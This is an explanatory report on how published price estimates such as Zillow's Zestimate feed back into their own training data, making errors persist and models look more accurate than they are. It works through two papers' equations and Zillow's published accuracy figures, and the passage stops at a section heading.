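# When a Pricing Model Learns from Its Own Predictions: Self-Fulfilling Feedback, Over-Confidence and Over-Reliance

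## How a price estimate gets into its own training data

A pricing model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates what an item would sell for. Its developers fit it to past sales and refit it as new sales come in. Companies now use such models to price houses, rented flats, personal loans and paintings. When a company publishes the estimates, they influence what some buyers offer and some sellers ask. The developers then add the resulting sale prices to the training data as facts about the market. This feedback loop means the model may score well partly because people follow its estimates.

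Malik and Manzoor (2023) give the main mathematical treatment of the loop in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* They argue that the loop makes the model over-confident, meaning its published error is smaller than its real error, and leads people to rely on the model more than they should. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) also found the loop in housing data but concluded that disturbances fade within months. Both papers study American houses and the estimates of a single property site, Zillow.

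### How the model values a house

To value a house, an appraiser looks up similar houses nearby that sold recently, called comparable sales or "comps". According to Zillow's *What’s the Difference Between a Human and Machine’s Home Valuation*, a typical appraiser picks about three, adjusts each price for differences (lowering it if the comp is larger, for example) and averages the results. Some American tax assessors also work from similar sales, mostly without a pricing model. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites a 2019 survey in which only 16% of assessors' offices used one.

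Zillow launched its home-value estimate, the Zestimate, in 2006. The company's explainer describes an older version, which was a weighted average over hundreds of comparable sales, with more weight on more similar houses. Zillow chose the weights that brought the model's estimates of recently sold homes closest to their actual sale prices. These sale prices are the labels, meaning the outcomes that the developers want the model to predict. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the labels, and retraining repeats this with newer labels.

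Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate* describes the company's switch in June 2021 to a single national neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights. The model's training labels are still sale prices. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* lists the inputs: tax records, home characteristics, earlier sales, market trends and, once a house is for sale, its list price, its days on the market and comparable homes in the area. Zillow publishes estimates for more than 110 million homes and refreshes most of them several times a week. It can refresh an estimate without retraining the model, so a new sale can change the neighbours' estimates as an input, and it can also become a label when Zillow next retrains the model.

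On a listing page, the Zestimate appears directly below the asking price, together with an estimated sales range. Zillow produces the range by quantile regression, which trains the model to output a low and a high price as well as the most likely one, and withholds the estimate if the range is too wide. The company also publishes an accuracy figure, calculated by comparing estimates with sales that took place after the training data ended. An estate agent's guide, *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, quotes the figures for August 2026: a median error of 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it. The list price probably accounts for much of the difference, since it is a strong predictor of the sale price and the model has it only for listed homes. The range and both error figures are evaluated against actual sale prices.

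### One house, once round the loop

Fu and colleagues break a typical sale into five steps, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose a house would sell for about $400,000 if nobody had seen an estimate of it. It has a damp cellar that appears in no public record, and its Zestimate is $420,000.

At first the house is off the market and nobody acts on the estimate. Then the owner decides to sell, sees the estimate of $420,000, and lists at $425,000 instead of the $410,000 they had in mind. Once the house is listed, Zillow recomputes the estimate with the asking price as an input, so the estimate now depends partly on a price it helped raise. Say it stays at $420,000. Buyers notice the cellar when they tour the house, but they have also seen the estimate, and the best offer is $406,000, up from the $400,000 it would have been without the estimate. The owner accepts, and Zillow records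 the sale and updates its estimates for this house and similar ones.

The estimate was $20,000 too high, and $6,000 of that error reached the sale price. People's reliance on the estimate is the share of the error that reaches the price, here 30%. The new label is $6,000 higher than it would have been, and nothing in the record distinguishes it from any other sale. When Zillow checks the estimate against the sale price, it measures an error of $14,000 rather than $20,000.

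If the model estimates the price of a house down the road by averaging twenty sales, this sale adds only $300 to the estimate. But if the whole street has damp cellars and the model has overrated all twenty houses in the same way, the average rises by the full $6,000, and the next owner to sell starts from that higher estimate.

Three agents interviewed for RISMedia's *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations* (2026) all report more conversations about automated valuations than before. Clients now bring in figures from chatbots as well as Zestimates, though one agent says smart clients take them with a grain of salt. Three agents are not much evidence, but Fu and colleagues measured the response directly and found that both list prices and sale prices move with the Zestimate. On its help page, Zillow denies that the Zestimate influences list prices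 and describes it as "intended to track the market, not drive it". Even if that is the intention, sellers may still use the estimate to set their prices.

### The price without the estimate

The story depends on the $400,000, which nobody ever observes. Anyone can look up the price of an IBM share because millions of identical shares change hands every day, but a particular house sells only a few times in many years. Malik and Manzoor therefore imagine the same house sold thousands of times, with sellers who guess differently, buyers who offer differently, and no estimate on show. The house's true value is the average of all those sale prices, which is what people's own tastes and guesses would have produced, on average, without the model.

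They illustrate the difference with a painting whose true value is $100. People enter a room with private guesses between $80 and $120, learn from one another, and the painting sells for between $96 and $104. If everyone also receives a machine estimate of $110 and gives it half the weight, the initial guesses run from $95 to $115 and the painting sells for between $103 and $107. Sale prices now vary less, but they average $5 too high. Talking to one another can reduce errors that differ from person to person, but not an error everyone got from the same source.

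One might reply that $105 is not a mistake. If the people in the room will pay $105, the painting is worth $105, and prices have always depended on opinions, many of them taken from other people. Zillow's explainer on appraisers assumes this view when it describes an estimate of $243,000 for a home that sold for $250,000 as within 3 percent "of the true value". Malik and Manzoor accept that the error would always be zero on this definition, but they answer that the contamination cannot last. They regard it as a short-run error in the prices of individual items, too high for some and too low for others, so it does not raise or lower the market as a whole.

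The point about direction is good and explains why a house-price index would show nothing. The point about time is weaker. The same paper later derives a state in which sale prices equal the model's estimates. It predicts a correction after that, when people lose trust in the model, but its equations don't include that correction.

A stronger defence of the term "true value" makes no assumption about how long the error lasts. Malik and Manzoor mention a house in Boston that Zillow valued at $122,000 as of 1 January 2020. A month later Zillow updated its algorithm, and the estimate for the same house on the same date became $148,000. Neither the house on that date nor its potential buyers had changed. If buyers would have paid more after seeing the second estimate, the extra came from a software update, and it is useful to have a name for the price without it. Readers who use "value" to mean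 whatever people pay can read "true value" as "price without the estimate", and all the results still hold. Whether anyone has been harmed is a separate question, since a buyer who overpays by $6,000 because of a bad estimate gets the money back if the next buyer sees the same bad estimate.

### Four problems it resembles

Models and their data can come apart in several other ways, and the pricing loop is easy to mix up with them.

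The most familiar problem is drift, where the market changes after the model is trained. When people start working from home, they will pay more for a spare room, and a model fitted to older sales undervalues that room until someone retrains it. *Price Prediction Turns Perilous* gives the example of Zillow, whose pricing trouble during Covid ended with the company closing a line of business. This kind of drift would happen even if no one used the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter their own outcomes, separates such external shifts from the internal ones that a deployed model causes. The distinction matters a great deal in practice because retraining on recent sales corrects drift but also sustains the loop in which the model learns from its own estimates.

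Leakage is a mistake in building a model that lets the answer into the inputs, so the model does well in tests and badly in use. Zillow's rule against leakage in its historical estimates means that a 2019 sale could not influence a 2018 Zestimate. The rule does not prevent the feedback loop, in which the 2018 estimate influences the 2019 sale.

Lenders have trouble with missing labels. A bank that trains a model on its past loans knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved, and it never learns how the rejected ones would have done. The labels it has may be perfectly sound, but they come from an unrepresentative group. A house that sells always yields a label, and the trouble is that the estimate has shifted it. (A bank can run into this second problem as well. Fybish and Susnjak give the case of a borrower whom the model rates as risky, who therefore pays a higher interest rate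 and for that reason becomes likelier to default.)

Some predictions defeat themselves. When an app forecasts a jam on the motorway, enough drivers may take another road that the jam never forms. The forecast then looks worse than it was, and the developers have a visible error to work on. House prices instead move towards the estimate, which hides part of its error.

### Where else the loop can take hold

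Malik and Manzoor expect their findings to apply to any market that meets three conditions. Two of these are that similar items have similar values and that those values shift gradually over time. A model can price one house from the sales of others only because similar houses have similar values, and it needs repeated retraining only because those values change.

People must also trade rarely. A homeowner sells perhaps once in ten years. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, buyers also trade rarely, so they get little practice at judging what a home is worth. People with so little experience of the market are unlikely to find out how the model works or where it goes wrong.

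The last condition for this feedback is that no price is independent of other people's opinions. A seller has to guess what buyers will pay. Buyers know their own taste, but they may have to resell one day, so they too have to guess what others will think. The estimate influences both, so neither can supply an independent price to check it against.

Traffic shows why this matters. Malik and Manzoor count Google Maps among the systems that meet the first two conditions, which is generous, since most drivers drive often. If the app wrongly sends everyone down a back lane, the lane fills up, journey times lengthen and the mistake shows up in the data, because a jam slows drivers down whatever they believe about it.

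Besides housing, they list crowdfunding, peer-to-peer lending (where individuals lend to one another through a website) and art auctions. Art may be the purest case, since a painting is seldom put up for sale and its price depends on little except what other people think of it. Loans fit less well because the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though that can be years after the model priced the loan. Rents are another candidate, because sites such as Airbnb suggest prices to landlords. But a host who lets by the night gets far more practice at pricing than a homeowner does, and Fu and colleagues cite research in which few Airbnb hosts accepted the suggested price.

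## How an error in the estimate passes into later estimates

How much the loop matters in any of these markets depends on how long a wrong estimate lasts. The extra $6,000 from the damp-cellar sale might fade from the estimates over the next few sales, or new errors might be added before it has gone. Which happens depends mostly on how much people rely on the estimate. Reliance changes over time, because people rely more on a model that looks accurate, but the arithmetic is much easier with reliance held fixed.

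### From one estimate to the next

Malik and Manzoor write reliance as α, a number from 0 to 1. Someone who sees an estimate gives it weight α and gives weight 1 − α to whatever they thought the house was worth before. The paper models a seller who guesses what buyers will offer, posts a price and learns from the response, and it finds that sale prices follow the same rule:

sale price = (1 − α) × true value + α × estimate + noise

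The noise is whatever makes one sale differ from another, such as an impatient seller or a buyer who especially likes the garden, and it averages zero. When α is 0, the estimate has no effect on the price, and when α is 1, the price equals the estimate.

α is an average over everyone in the market. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, demonstrated the loop on an example housing-price system. In *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems* (2023), Khritankov went on to split people's dependence on a model into a usage rate (how often they use its predictions) and adherence (how closely they follow them). If 60% of people look at the estimate and those people move halfway towards it, α is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if everyone looked and moved three-tenths of the way, and the average sale price would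 be the same.

On the model's side, Malik and Manzoor start from a general description of training. The developers penalise the model for missing sale prices and for treating similar houses differently. The penalty for differences sorts the houses into groups, and the model then values each house at the average price of recent sales in its group:

next estimate = average sale price of comparable houses

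Call one full pass of display, sale and retraining a round, and let the error be the estimate minus the true value. Assume for now that all the houses in a group have the same true value and the same estimate. The price rule then says that each house sells for its true value, plus α times the error, plus noise. Averaging those prices gives the next estimate. But by the time anyone sees that estimate, tastes have moved and so has the true value. Subtracting the new true value from the new estimate leaves

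next error = α × present error + averaged noise − change in true value

So a fraction α of the old error survives each round, and some new error joins it.

Suppose a group of houses is worth $500,000 each, but the model values each at $550,000. This example sets α at 0.5 and, to isolate the old error, leaves out noise and changes in taste.

| Round | Estimate | Error | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
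| 1 | $550,000 | $50,000 | $525,000 |
| 2 | $525,000 | $25,000 | $512,500 |
| 3 | $512,500 | $12,500 | $506,250 |
| 4 | $506,250 | $6,250 | $503,125 |

After four rounds, the model's estimate for the houses is $503,125. The estimate moved back towards the true value without anyone at the company noticing or fixing a mistake, because half of every price still came from people's own judgement, which was right on average.

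### How long is a round?

After k rounds, a fraction α^k of the original error remains, so the error's half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(α) rounds. When α is 0.15, the half-life is about 0.4 rounds, and most of the error is gone before the second set of sales. The half-life is 1 round when α is 0.5, about 6.6 when α is 0.9 and about 69 when α is 0.99, so a small increase in reliance prolongs an error far more when reliance is already high.

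How many months an error lasts depends on the length of a round. Malik and Manzoor suggest a year as the length of a training period, while Fu and colleagues simulate the loop in steps of one week. With α at 0.9, an error would take more than six years to halve on a yearly cycle and less than seven weeks on a weekly one. This difference explains part of the disagreement between the two papers about whether errors last. Zillow's frequent refreshes are a poor guide to the length of a round, since a refresh corrects nothing until some houses have sold.

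A real model also uses more than the latest week of prices. Averaging over a longer period lowers the peak of the resulting error but makes it last longer, and the total stays the same. Fu and colleagues note that Zillow's model usually tracks prices over a longer period, perhaps six months, and they count this as a safeguard because a brief disturbance barely moves a six-month average. But the bad prices also stay in that average for six months. Suppose every estimate is $10,000 too high for one week. Each dollar of error in the estimates adds α dollars to sale prices, and those prices eventually pass their full weight into later estimates, however long the window. The weekly errors therefore add up to $10,000/(1 − α) in the end, whether the model averages over one week or twenty-six.

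### New errors arrive before the old ones fade

A single error always dies out when α is below 1. But in a working market, shifting tastes and noisy sales keep adding new errors, so each round starts with what remains of all the earlier ones. The overall error can therefore stay high even though each individual error is dying out.

Variance, the average squared error, is the convenient measure here. Let S be the variance of the new error that enters each round, and assume that new errors are unrelated to old ones. (Malik and Manzoor assume that true values follow a random walk, in which nobody can predict the next change from the last.) Multiplying an error by α multiplies its variance by α², so

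next variance = α² × present variance + S

The variance stops changing when it equals α² times itself plus S, which happens at

long-run variance = S/(1 − α²)

When α is 0.15, the variance of the error is only 2% more than S. It is a third more at 0.5, more than five times S at 0.9 and about fifty times S at 0.99. The typical error in dollars is the square root of the variance, so it rises less steeply, to about 2.3 times √S at 0.9 and seven times √S at 0.99. The variance grows without limit as α approaches 1. When α is exactly 1, past errors don't fade, and the variance rises by another S every round.

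The two sources of new error behave differently as reliance rises. People who all look at the same number disagree less, so their sale prices are less noisy. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the variance of this noise shrinks in proportion to (1 − α)², which is fast enough to outweigh the build-up of error. The noise's contribution to the long-run variance is proportional to (1 − α)²/(1 − α²) = (1 − α)/(1 + α), which falls to zero as α approaches 1.

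When buyers' tastes change, high reliance on the estimate slows the correction that retraining should bring. Suppose buyers begin to value a spare room at $20,000 more in a market where α is 0.9. Prices still depend mostly on the old estimate, so the first sales after the change are only $2,000 higher, and the model learns only a tenth of the change. At high reliance, nearly all of the long-run error comes from market changes that prices do not yet fully reflect.

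Fu and colleagues are right that any one disturbance fades, but the amount of error present at a given moment also depends on S and on how much of the earlier error is left.

The same kind of recursion occurs outside housing. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies predictors whose use changes the data they learn from. Each retraining moves the predictor towards an equilibrium, but the limited sample adds new error. The paper uses the first several retrainings to reduce the starting error, then averages the later versions to reduce the sampling noise. This makes sense when the equilibrium is fixed, but in a housing market where tastes keep changing, the average would be made up of out-of-date models.

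### When the estimate only partly follows prices

So far the estimate has moved dollar for dollar with comparable sale prices. A real model has other inputs, such as tax records and floor areas, so a $1 rise in comparable prices raises the estimate by b dollars, where b may be less than 1. If the estimates are $1 too high, sale prices rise by α dollars, and the next estimates rise by α × b dollars. This product is the loop gain, the fraction of an error that remains after one round of display, sale and retraining.

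If the rest of the estimate tracks the true value, the earlier results hold with α × b in place of α. When α is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the gain is 0.72. The half-life drops from 6.6 rounds to 2.1, and the long-run variance drops from about 5.3 × S to 2.1 × S. Even if α reached 1, the gain would be only 0.8 and the errors would stay bounded. A model with a reliable source of information apart from recent prices is therefore much safer than one without.

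The other inputs may not be independent of the old error. The list price brings some of it back in, as it did in the damp-cellar sale. The error doesn't change a home's floor area, but the model learned what a square foot is worth from the same sale prices. If every price in a city is 5% too high, a fully retrained model will probably overvalue every square foot and every bathroom by 5% too. So a value of b measured from how estimates respond to a handful of new sales may understate the gain over a full retraining.

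Fu and colleagues' simulation includes the effect of estimates on list prices. They create 10,000 comparable houses that would each sell for 100 without an estimate, and run the market for twenty weeks with accurate estimates to check that the setup produces no error of its own. In week 21 they add a random amount, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, to every estimate. List prices and sale prices jump, then return to their starting levels after about sixty weeks. They say prices recover because each step, from estimate to list price to new estimate to sale price, passes on only part of the error, which means the loop gain is below 1.

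Sixty weeks is quite slow when the gain is below 1 and rounds are weekly. This is probably because a listed house in the simulation keeps its list price and estimate until it sells, and at normal prices only about one in eighteen sells each week. In a second run, Fu and colleagues disturb one week's sale prices instead of the estimates, and prices recover in about twenty weeks.

When they also tried errors that averaged zero across the houses, with some estimates too high and others too low, average prices hardly moved. Their 20% error persisted for a year because all 10,000 houses shared it. This difference between shared errors and errors that average out is a weak point in Malik and Manzoor's derivation.

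### Three sources of error, and what averaging removes

Malik and Manzoor no longer assume that all houses in a group are alike, and they divide the error in an estimate into three parts. The first comes from changes in tastes between the sales and the next estimate. The second comes from each house's unpriced features, meaning anything that sets it apart from its group, like the damp cellar. The third arises because the group's average price comes from a finite sample of sales, so it differs from the group's average true value.

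The number of groups, Q, sets a tradeoff between the last two parts. If N houses sell in a round, each group has N/Q sales. Using more groups gives closer matches and fewer unpriced features, but each average covers fewer sales and is therefore noisier. The paper holds Q fixed, but notes that a company free to choose Q would respond to rising reliance by using more, smaller groups, because sale prices would look less noisy than before. It also notes that smaller groups would make the feedback worse.

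Old errors get back in through the finite sample, because each sale price contains α times the error in that house's estimate. Malik and Manzoor treat these errors as independent from house to house. Averaging N/Q independent errors divides their variance by N/Q, so the fraction of the variance that carries over to the next round is only α²Q/N. With twenty sales to a group and α at 0.9, that is about 4%. The paper's formula for the true error, the variance of the gap between estimate and true value, is then

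true error = (taste variance + unpriced-feature variance + averaged-noise variance)/(1 − α²Q/N)

The paper next sets the denominator to 1, on the grounds that it is already very close to 1. This removes the feedback from the formula. Reliance then affects only the noise, which it multiplies by (1 − α)², so the true error should fall slightly as reliance rises. The paper's next equation has it rising because of a sign mistake. The factor (1 − α)² equals 1 − α(2 − α), but the paper adds the α(2 − α) term instead of subtracting it. Its first proposition, that reliance always makes the true error larger, depends on the wrong sign. With the denominator restored, reliance can raise or lower the true error, but with twenty sales to a group the feedback can raise it by about 5% at most.

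The proposition can still hold, at least for high reliance, if we drop the assumption that the errors are independent. Malik and Manzoor's own averaging rule gives good reason to drop it, because the rule assigns every house in a group the same estimate. Averaging twenty copies of the same error does not reduce it, as in the example of the street with damp cellars.

The derivation that follows is not theirs and has no published source behind it. It needs only their price rule and their averaging rule, with two assumptions: tastes change in the same way for the whole group, and the houses that sell are typical of it. Split the error in each house's estimate into a shared part, which is the group's estimate minus the group's average true value, and a private part, which is the house's own difference from that average. In the average sale price the private parts cancel, since some houses are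 better than the group's average and others worse. The shared part is the same in every sale, so α times the shared error remains:

next shared error = α × present shared error + averaged noise − change in the group's true value

The recursion is the same as for identical houses. In each round, a fraction α² of the previous variance carries over, however many sales the model averages, and the variance settles at S/(1 − α²), where S is the taste variance plus the averaged-noise variance. Features the model doesn't price add their own variance but don't feed back into later estimates. For example, the model will keep overvaluing a house with a damp cellar, but the error won't grow from round to round.

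Errors may also be partly shared. If the errors of any two houses in the group have correlation ρ, the fraction of variance that carries over is α² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)Q/N). For α of 0.5 and twenty sales, this fraction is about 1% if the errors are independent, 13% if their correlation is one half, and 25% if they are identical.

Some invented but plausible figures show when the distinction matters. Suppose tastes typically shift a house's value by $10,000 each round, unpriced features add or subtract $20,000, and people's private valuations are typically off by $30,000. Each group has twenty sales, and bargaining reduces the variance of valuations to a sixth of its original size, as in Malik and Manzoor's simple model. The table gives the typical error in an estimate, which is the square root of the true error.

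| Reliance (α) | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| 0.15 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| 0.5 | $22,500 | $23,100 |
| 0.9 | $22,800 | $30,400 |
| 0.99 | $22,900 | $73,700 |

Up to a reliance of about one half, it hardly matters which assumption is right, because unpriced features cause far more error than anything else. The shared error makes the typical mistake a third larger at a reliance of 0.9 and more than three times as large at 0.99.

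Malik and Manzoor describe a shared error in their discussion of price bubbles. In their example, a dozen unusually high sales push up the estimates for all houses between 1,500 and 2,000 square feet in one Austin neighbourhood. Such errors may nearly cancel across the city, but the model computes its averages within the neighbourhood, where the errors are all in the same direction.

Real groups are less sharply separated than these. A national neural network learns partly from the next street and partly from similar houses in other cities, which dilutes a mistake confined to one street. A mistake across a whole region has nothing nearby to dilute it, so it should have a higher loop gain and last longer.

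## Why the model looks more accurate than it is

A company cannot measure its model's true error, because nobody observes a house's true value. It can only compare the estimate with the eventual sale price. The variance of the gap between the two is the stated error, and the accuracy figures and ranges that companies publish are versions of it. If everyone ignored the estimates, the stated error would slightly overstate the true error. But when people rely on an estimate, the sale price moves towards it and the gap shrinks, although the estimate is no better than before. If people rely on the estimates enough, the stated error falls below the true error, and the model is over-confident.

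### The part of the error that disappears

In the damp-cellar sale, reliance hid $6,000 of a $20,000 error. The same arithmetic applies to any sale. The price is the true value, plus α times the error in the estimate, plus noise, and subtracting that from the estimate leaves

estimate − sale price = (1 − α) × error − noise

To turn this into a variance, Malik and Manzoor assume that the noise in a new sale has nothing to do with the error in an estimate made beforehand, so the two variances add. The noise is what remains of people's disagreement about the price. Before they see the estimate, their valuations vary around the true value by the private error. Giving weight α to the same number multiplies that variance by (1 − α)². Offers and bargaining then reduce it to a fraction δ of what it was. Adding the two parts gives

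stated error = (1 − α)² × (true error + δ × private error)

The paper gives δ as 1/6 in its simple model, where a seller's first guess about offers is equally likely to be too low, right or too high, and the seller learns the truth after one round of offers. Those assumptions seem to give 1/12 instead, because the only variation left in sale prices comes from the third of sellers who guess low and sell at once. The term is small either way, so the figures below keep 1/6.

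Suppose the model's estimates and people's own valuations are both typically off by $10,000. Holding the true error fixed, the formula gives these typical errors (the square roots of the variances):

| Reliance (α) | True error | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,800 |
| 0.15 | $10,000 | $9,200 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $5,400 |
| 0.9 | $10,000 | $1,100 |

With no reliance, the model is a little better than it looks. An estimate can be exactly right and still miss the sale price because the seller was in a hurry, and the company counts that miss against the model. The two errors are equal when

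α = 1 − 1/√(1 + δ × private error/true error)

which is about 7% here (4% if δ is 1/12). Above that level the model is over-confident. If people's typical mistake is twice the model's, the crossover is at 23%, and if it is half the model's, the crossover is at only 2%. So over-confidence needs the least reliance where the model is poor compared with people's own judgement, although people in such a market also have the least reason to rely on it.

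### Why a fresh test set does not help

A model can memorise the quirks of the sales it trains on, so developers, including Zillow's, normally test it on held-out sales, which are not used in training. Malik and Manzoor accept that this would be the correct way to measure confidence if there were no feedback loop.

The formula above already describes a held-out test, though, because the sale happens after the model produces the estimate, and the model has not trained on that sale. But the buyer and the seller have seen the estimate. Choosing later sales or collecting more of them doesn't change this. With millions of sales, a company knows its stated error very precisely, but it is still the wrong quantity. Zillow also reports that its estimates are about as likely to be above the sale price as below it. This suggests little systematic bias, but it can't reveal the loop either, because errors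 in Malik and Manzoor's model average zero across the market at any level of reliance.

The displayed range has the same problem because Zillow fits it to sale prices. Suppose that, if no estimate were displayed, most prices for a certain kind of house would fall within a band $100,000 wide around the estimate. If α is 0.3, displaying the estimate narrows that band to $70,000, and the model learns the narrower band. Zillow withholds estimates that are too uncertain, so a range narrowed by reliance can also lead it to publish an estimate it would otherwise have withheld.

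A more accurate replacement model can also score worse than the old one. This follows from the price rule, although Malik and Manzoor don't discuss it. Zillow tests new versions by backtesting, which means training and scoring them on historical data. The buyers and sellers in that data saw the old model's estimates, so their prices contain some of the old model's errors. Suppose a new model gives the exact true value of every house. It misses each sale price by α times the old error, plus noise, while the old model misses by 1 − α times the old error, plus the same noise. When the reliance α is one half, the perfect model only ties with the old one, and when α is higher, it scores worse.

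An imperfect new model is at an even greater disadvantage. If its errors are unrelated to the old model's, it scores better only when the variance of its true error is below (1 − 2α) times the old model's. Its typical error must be at least 16% smaller to tie at a reliance of 0.15, and 37% smaller at 0.3. In practice, the new model probably shares many of the old one's errors, since both learn from much the same sales. That reduces the disadvantage, but only because the new model scores better for repeating mistakes that people have already built into prices.

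Developers also use the stated error to choose settings, such as how finely to group houses. Say people's private valuations are typically off by $30,000, so that the noise in one sale price has a variance of 150 million (in squared dollars). Averaging twenty sales reduces this to 7.5 million, and averaging ten reduces it to 15 million. Splitting each group of twenty in half therefore adds 7.5 million of noise, which is more than the split removes if it reduces the variance from unpriced features by 5 million. But at a reliance of one half, the noise is only a quarter as large, so the split adds only about 1.9 million and lowers the stated error.

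At any fixed level of reliance, choosing the finer groups is sound, because in Malik and Manzoor's formula the grouping with the lowest stated error also has the lowest true error. But sale prices agree this closely only because people are using the same estimate. If people stop using it, the full noise returns, and the model is averaging too few sales to reduce it enough.

### Which of the propositions hold

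Malik and Manzoor's first proposition, that any reliance raises the true error, depends on the sign mistake in their formula. With the sign corrected and the full denominator kept, their equations support the proposition only when

α/(2 − α) > δ × private error/true error without reliance

When the private and true errors are equal, the model becomes less accurate only if reliance exceeds about 29%. Below that, reliance makes the model slightly more accurate, because sale prices become less noisy and so make better labels. If the private error is at least six times the true error, any level of reliance reduces the true error. The number of sales in a group affects how much the accuracy changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

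That calculation treats the errors of different houses as independent. If all the houses in a group share an error, the condition becomes

α/(1 − α) > 2 × averaged noise/taste variance

which is usually easier to meet. In the invented market used earlier to compare shared and independent errors, the true error exceeds its starting level once reliance passes 13% if the error is shared, against 46% if errors are independent. So the proposition is false as a general statement but true for high reliance in most plausible markets.

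The second proposition is the one about over-confidence: above some level of reliance, the stated error is smaller than the true error. The printed proof uses the first proposition to show that there is only one such crossover, but it can do without it. Rearranging the stated-error formula, the model is over-confident when

true error × (1/(1 − α)² − 1) > δ × private error

As α goes from 0 to 1, the bracket rises from zero to infinity. Lower noise may reduce the true error slightly over that range, but never enough to offset the rise, so there is still exactly one crossover. The sign mistake hardly moves the crossover. With equal private and true errors and twenty sales per group, correcting the sign changes the true error by less than 2%.

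According to the third proposition, more reliance lowers the stated error once reliance is above a certain threshold. The threshold in the paper turns out to be zero or negative whenever each group has at least one sale, so the result is stronger than it looks: every increase in reliance lowers the stated error. This remains so with the sign corrected, and also with shared errors. In the same invented market, with shared errors, the typical errors are:

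| Reliance (α) | True error | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22,500 | $25,600 |
| 0.15 | $22,500 | $21,800 |
| 0.5 | $23,100 | $13,100 |
| 0.9 | $30,400 | $3,300 |
| 0.99 | $73,700 | $700 |

From the first row to the last, the true error more than triples while the stated error falls by 97%. A company that tracked only the stated error would think its model had become almost perfect.

### The wider range of June 2021

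Real companies don't publish their models' true error alongside the stated error, so the evidence for over-confidence is indirect. Malik and Manzoor point to Zillow's switch to its neural network on 15 June 2021, after which the displayed ranges widened even though the estimates became more accurate. The average width of the range rose from 22.69% of the estimate in the three months before the update to 24.66% in the three months after. Over the same periods, the average gap between estimate and sale price fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, and the 95th-percentile gap fell from 23.41% to 16.37%. Malik and Manzoor explain this by suggesting that the old ranges were too narrow until Zillow fixed them, but they offer it only as a sign that over-confidence is plausible.

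The old ranges look narrow. On average, they extended about 11% either side of the estimate, while one estimate in twenty missed by more than 23%. They would clearly have failed if Zillow had meant them to contain 95% of sales, but the company describes the range only as covering the most likely prices.

The feedback loop produces a range that fits actual sale prices well but is too narrow for the prices people would have paid without the estimate. A range that is clearly too narrow for actual sale prices would therefore be evidence of an ordinary calibration fault, which anyone with a list of sales can find, rather than of the loop. The loop should also shrink the range and the measured error together, but in June 2021 they moved in opposite directions. The simplest explanation is that Zillow introduced a new model with its own way of producing ranges. A change in which houses received an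 estimate could also have altered the average width.

### Listed and unlisted homes

A more striking pattern in Zillow's published figures is that its estimates are more accurate for homes on the market than for homes off it. Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm* (June 2019) announced a median error below 2% for listed homes. Inman's *Zillow claims Zestimate now more accurate thanks to tech update* (2021) gives 6.9% for unlisted homes after the switch to the neural network, down one percentage point. Fu and colleagues recorded both figures in March 2022, Zillow published new ones in July 2025, and *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* quotes those for August 2026.

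| Date | Listed homes | Unlisted homes |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | under 2% | – |
| June 2021 | – | 6.9% |
| March 2022 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| July 2025 | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| August 2026 | 1.78% | 7.20% |

These errors are medians, so half the estimates are off by more. In the 2025 figures, about one in six unlisted homes sold for over 20% more or less than its estimate, compared with about one in 85 listed homes. In Pittsburgh, the median error was 11.37% for unlisted homes and 2.39% for listed ones.

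The model looks four times more accurate once a house goes up for sale probably because it can then use the list price, not because it has become four times better at judging houses. The 2019 update was the first to use list prices directly, which Zillow said help show what owners believe their homes are worth. A few months earlier, according to Kiplinger's *Zillow Moves to Improve Home Price Estimates*, the national error was 4.5%, down from about 14% in 2006, though that figure may cover a different set of homes. For listed homes, Zillow compares the sale price with the last estimate before the home went under contract, when the model already had the list price.

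In Malik and Manzoor's data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, 55% of homes sold at or within 1% of their list price. Someone who used the list price as their prediction would therefore have had a median error of 1% or less across all the homes, without knowing anything else about them.

Using the list price can also make an estimate look better while making it a worse measure of value. Suppose a house has a true value of $400,000, and its estimate before listing is exactly right. An optimistic owner lists it at $425,000, and a keen buyer pays $418,000. If the list price has raised the estimate to $415,000, the measured error is $3,000 instead of $18,000, but the true error has risen from zero to $15,000. The stated-error formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that the estimate contains no information about the noise in the coming sale. For listed homes, the published figure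 may therefore overstate the model's accuracy even more than the formula implies.

Nobody in that example looked at the estimate. The model copied the seller's list price, so the gap in error rates between listed and unlisted homes would exist even if every buyer and seller ignored Zillow, and it doesn't prove that there is a feedback loop. Some of the gap may still come from a loop, because an owner who sets the list price with the Zestimate in mind passes an old estimate into the new one, but the error rates alone can't separate this effect from simple copying. Zillow isn't wrong to use the list price if the aim is to forecast what a home will sell for, but doing so makes the estimate less useful to a seller who wants a second opinion. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* recommends writing the estimate down before listing, because a later move towards the list price is "closer to an echo" than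 a confirmation.

The figures for unlisted homes are a better test of the theory because the model has no current list price to use. If people had come to rely on these estimates much more heavily since 2021, the stated error should have fallen. Instead it has stayed at around 7%, and was 7.49% more than a year after the neural network's launch. A harder market could have hidden a fall, and so could the growth in coverage from about 104 million homes to 116 million. But 7% is far above the near-zero error that the theory predicts when people rely on the estimate almost completely.

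## Why people rely on stated confidence

So far, this report has treated reliance as a fixed number. In practice, people decide how much weight to give an estimate, and a published error of 2% or 7% is one of the few things they can base that decision on. Malik and Manzoor therefore let reliance depend on the stated error. A smaller stated error can lead people to rely on the model more, which shrinks the stated error further.

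### How much weight an estimate deserves

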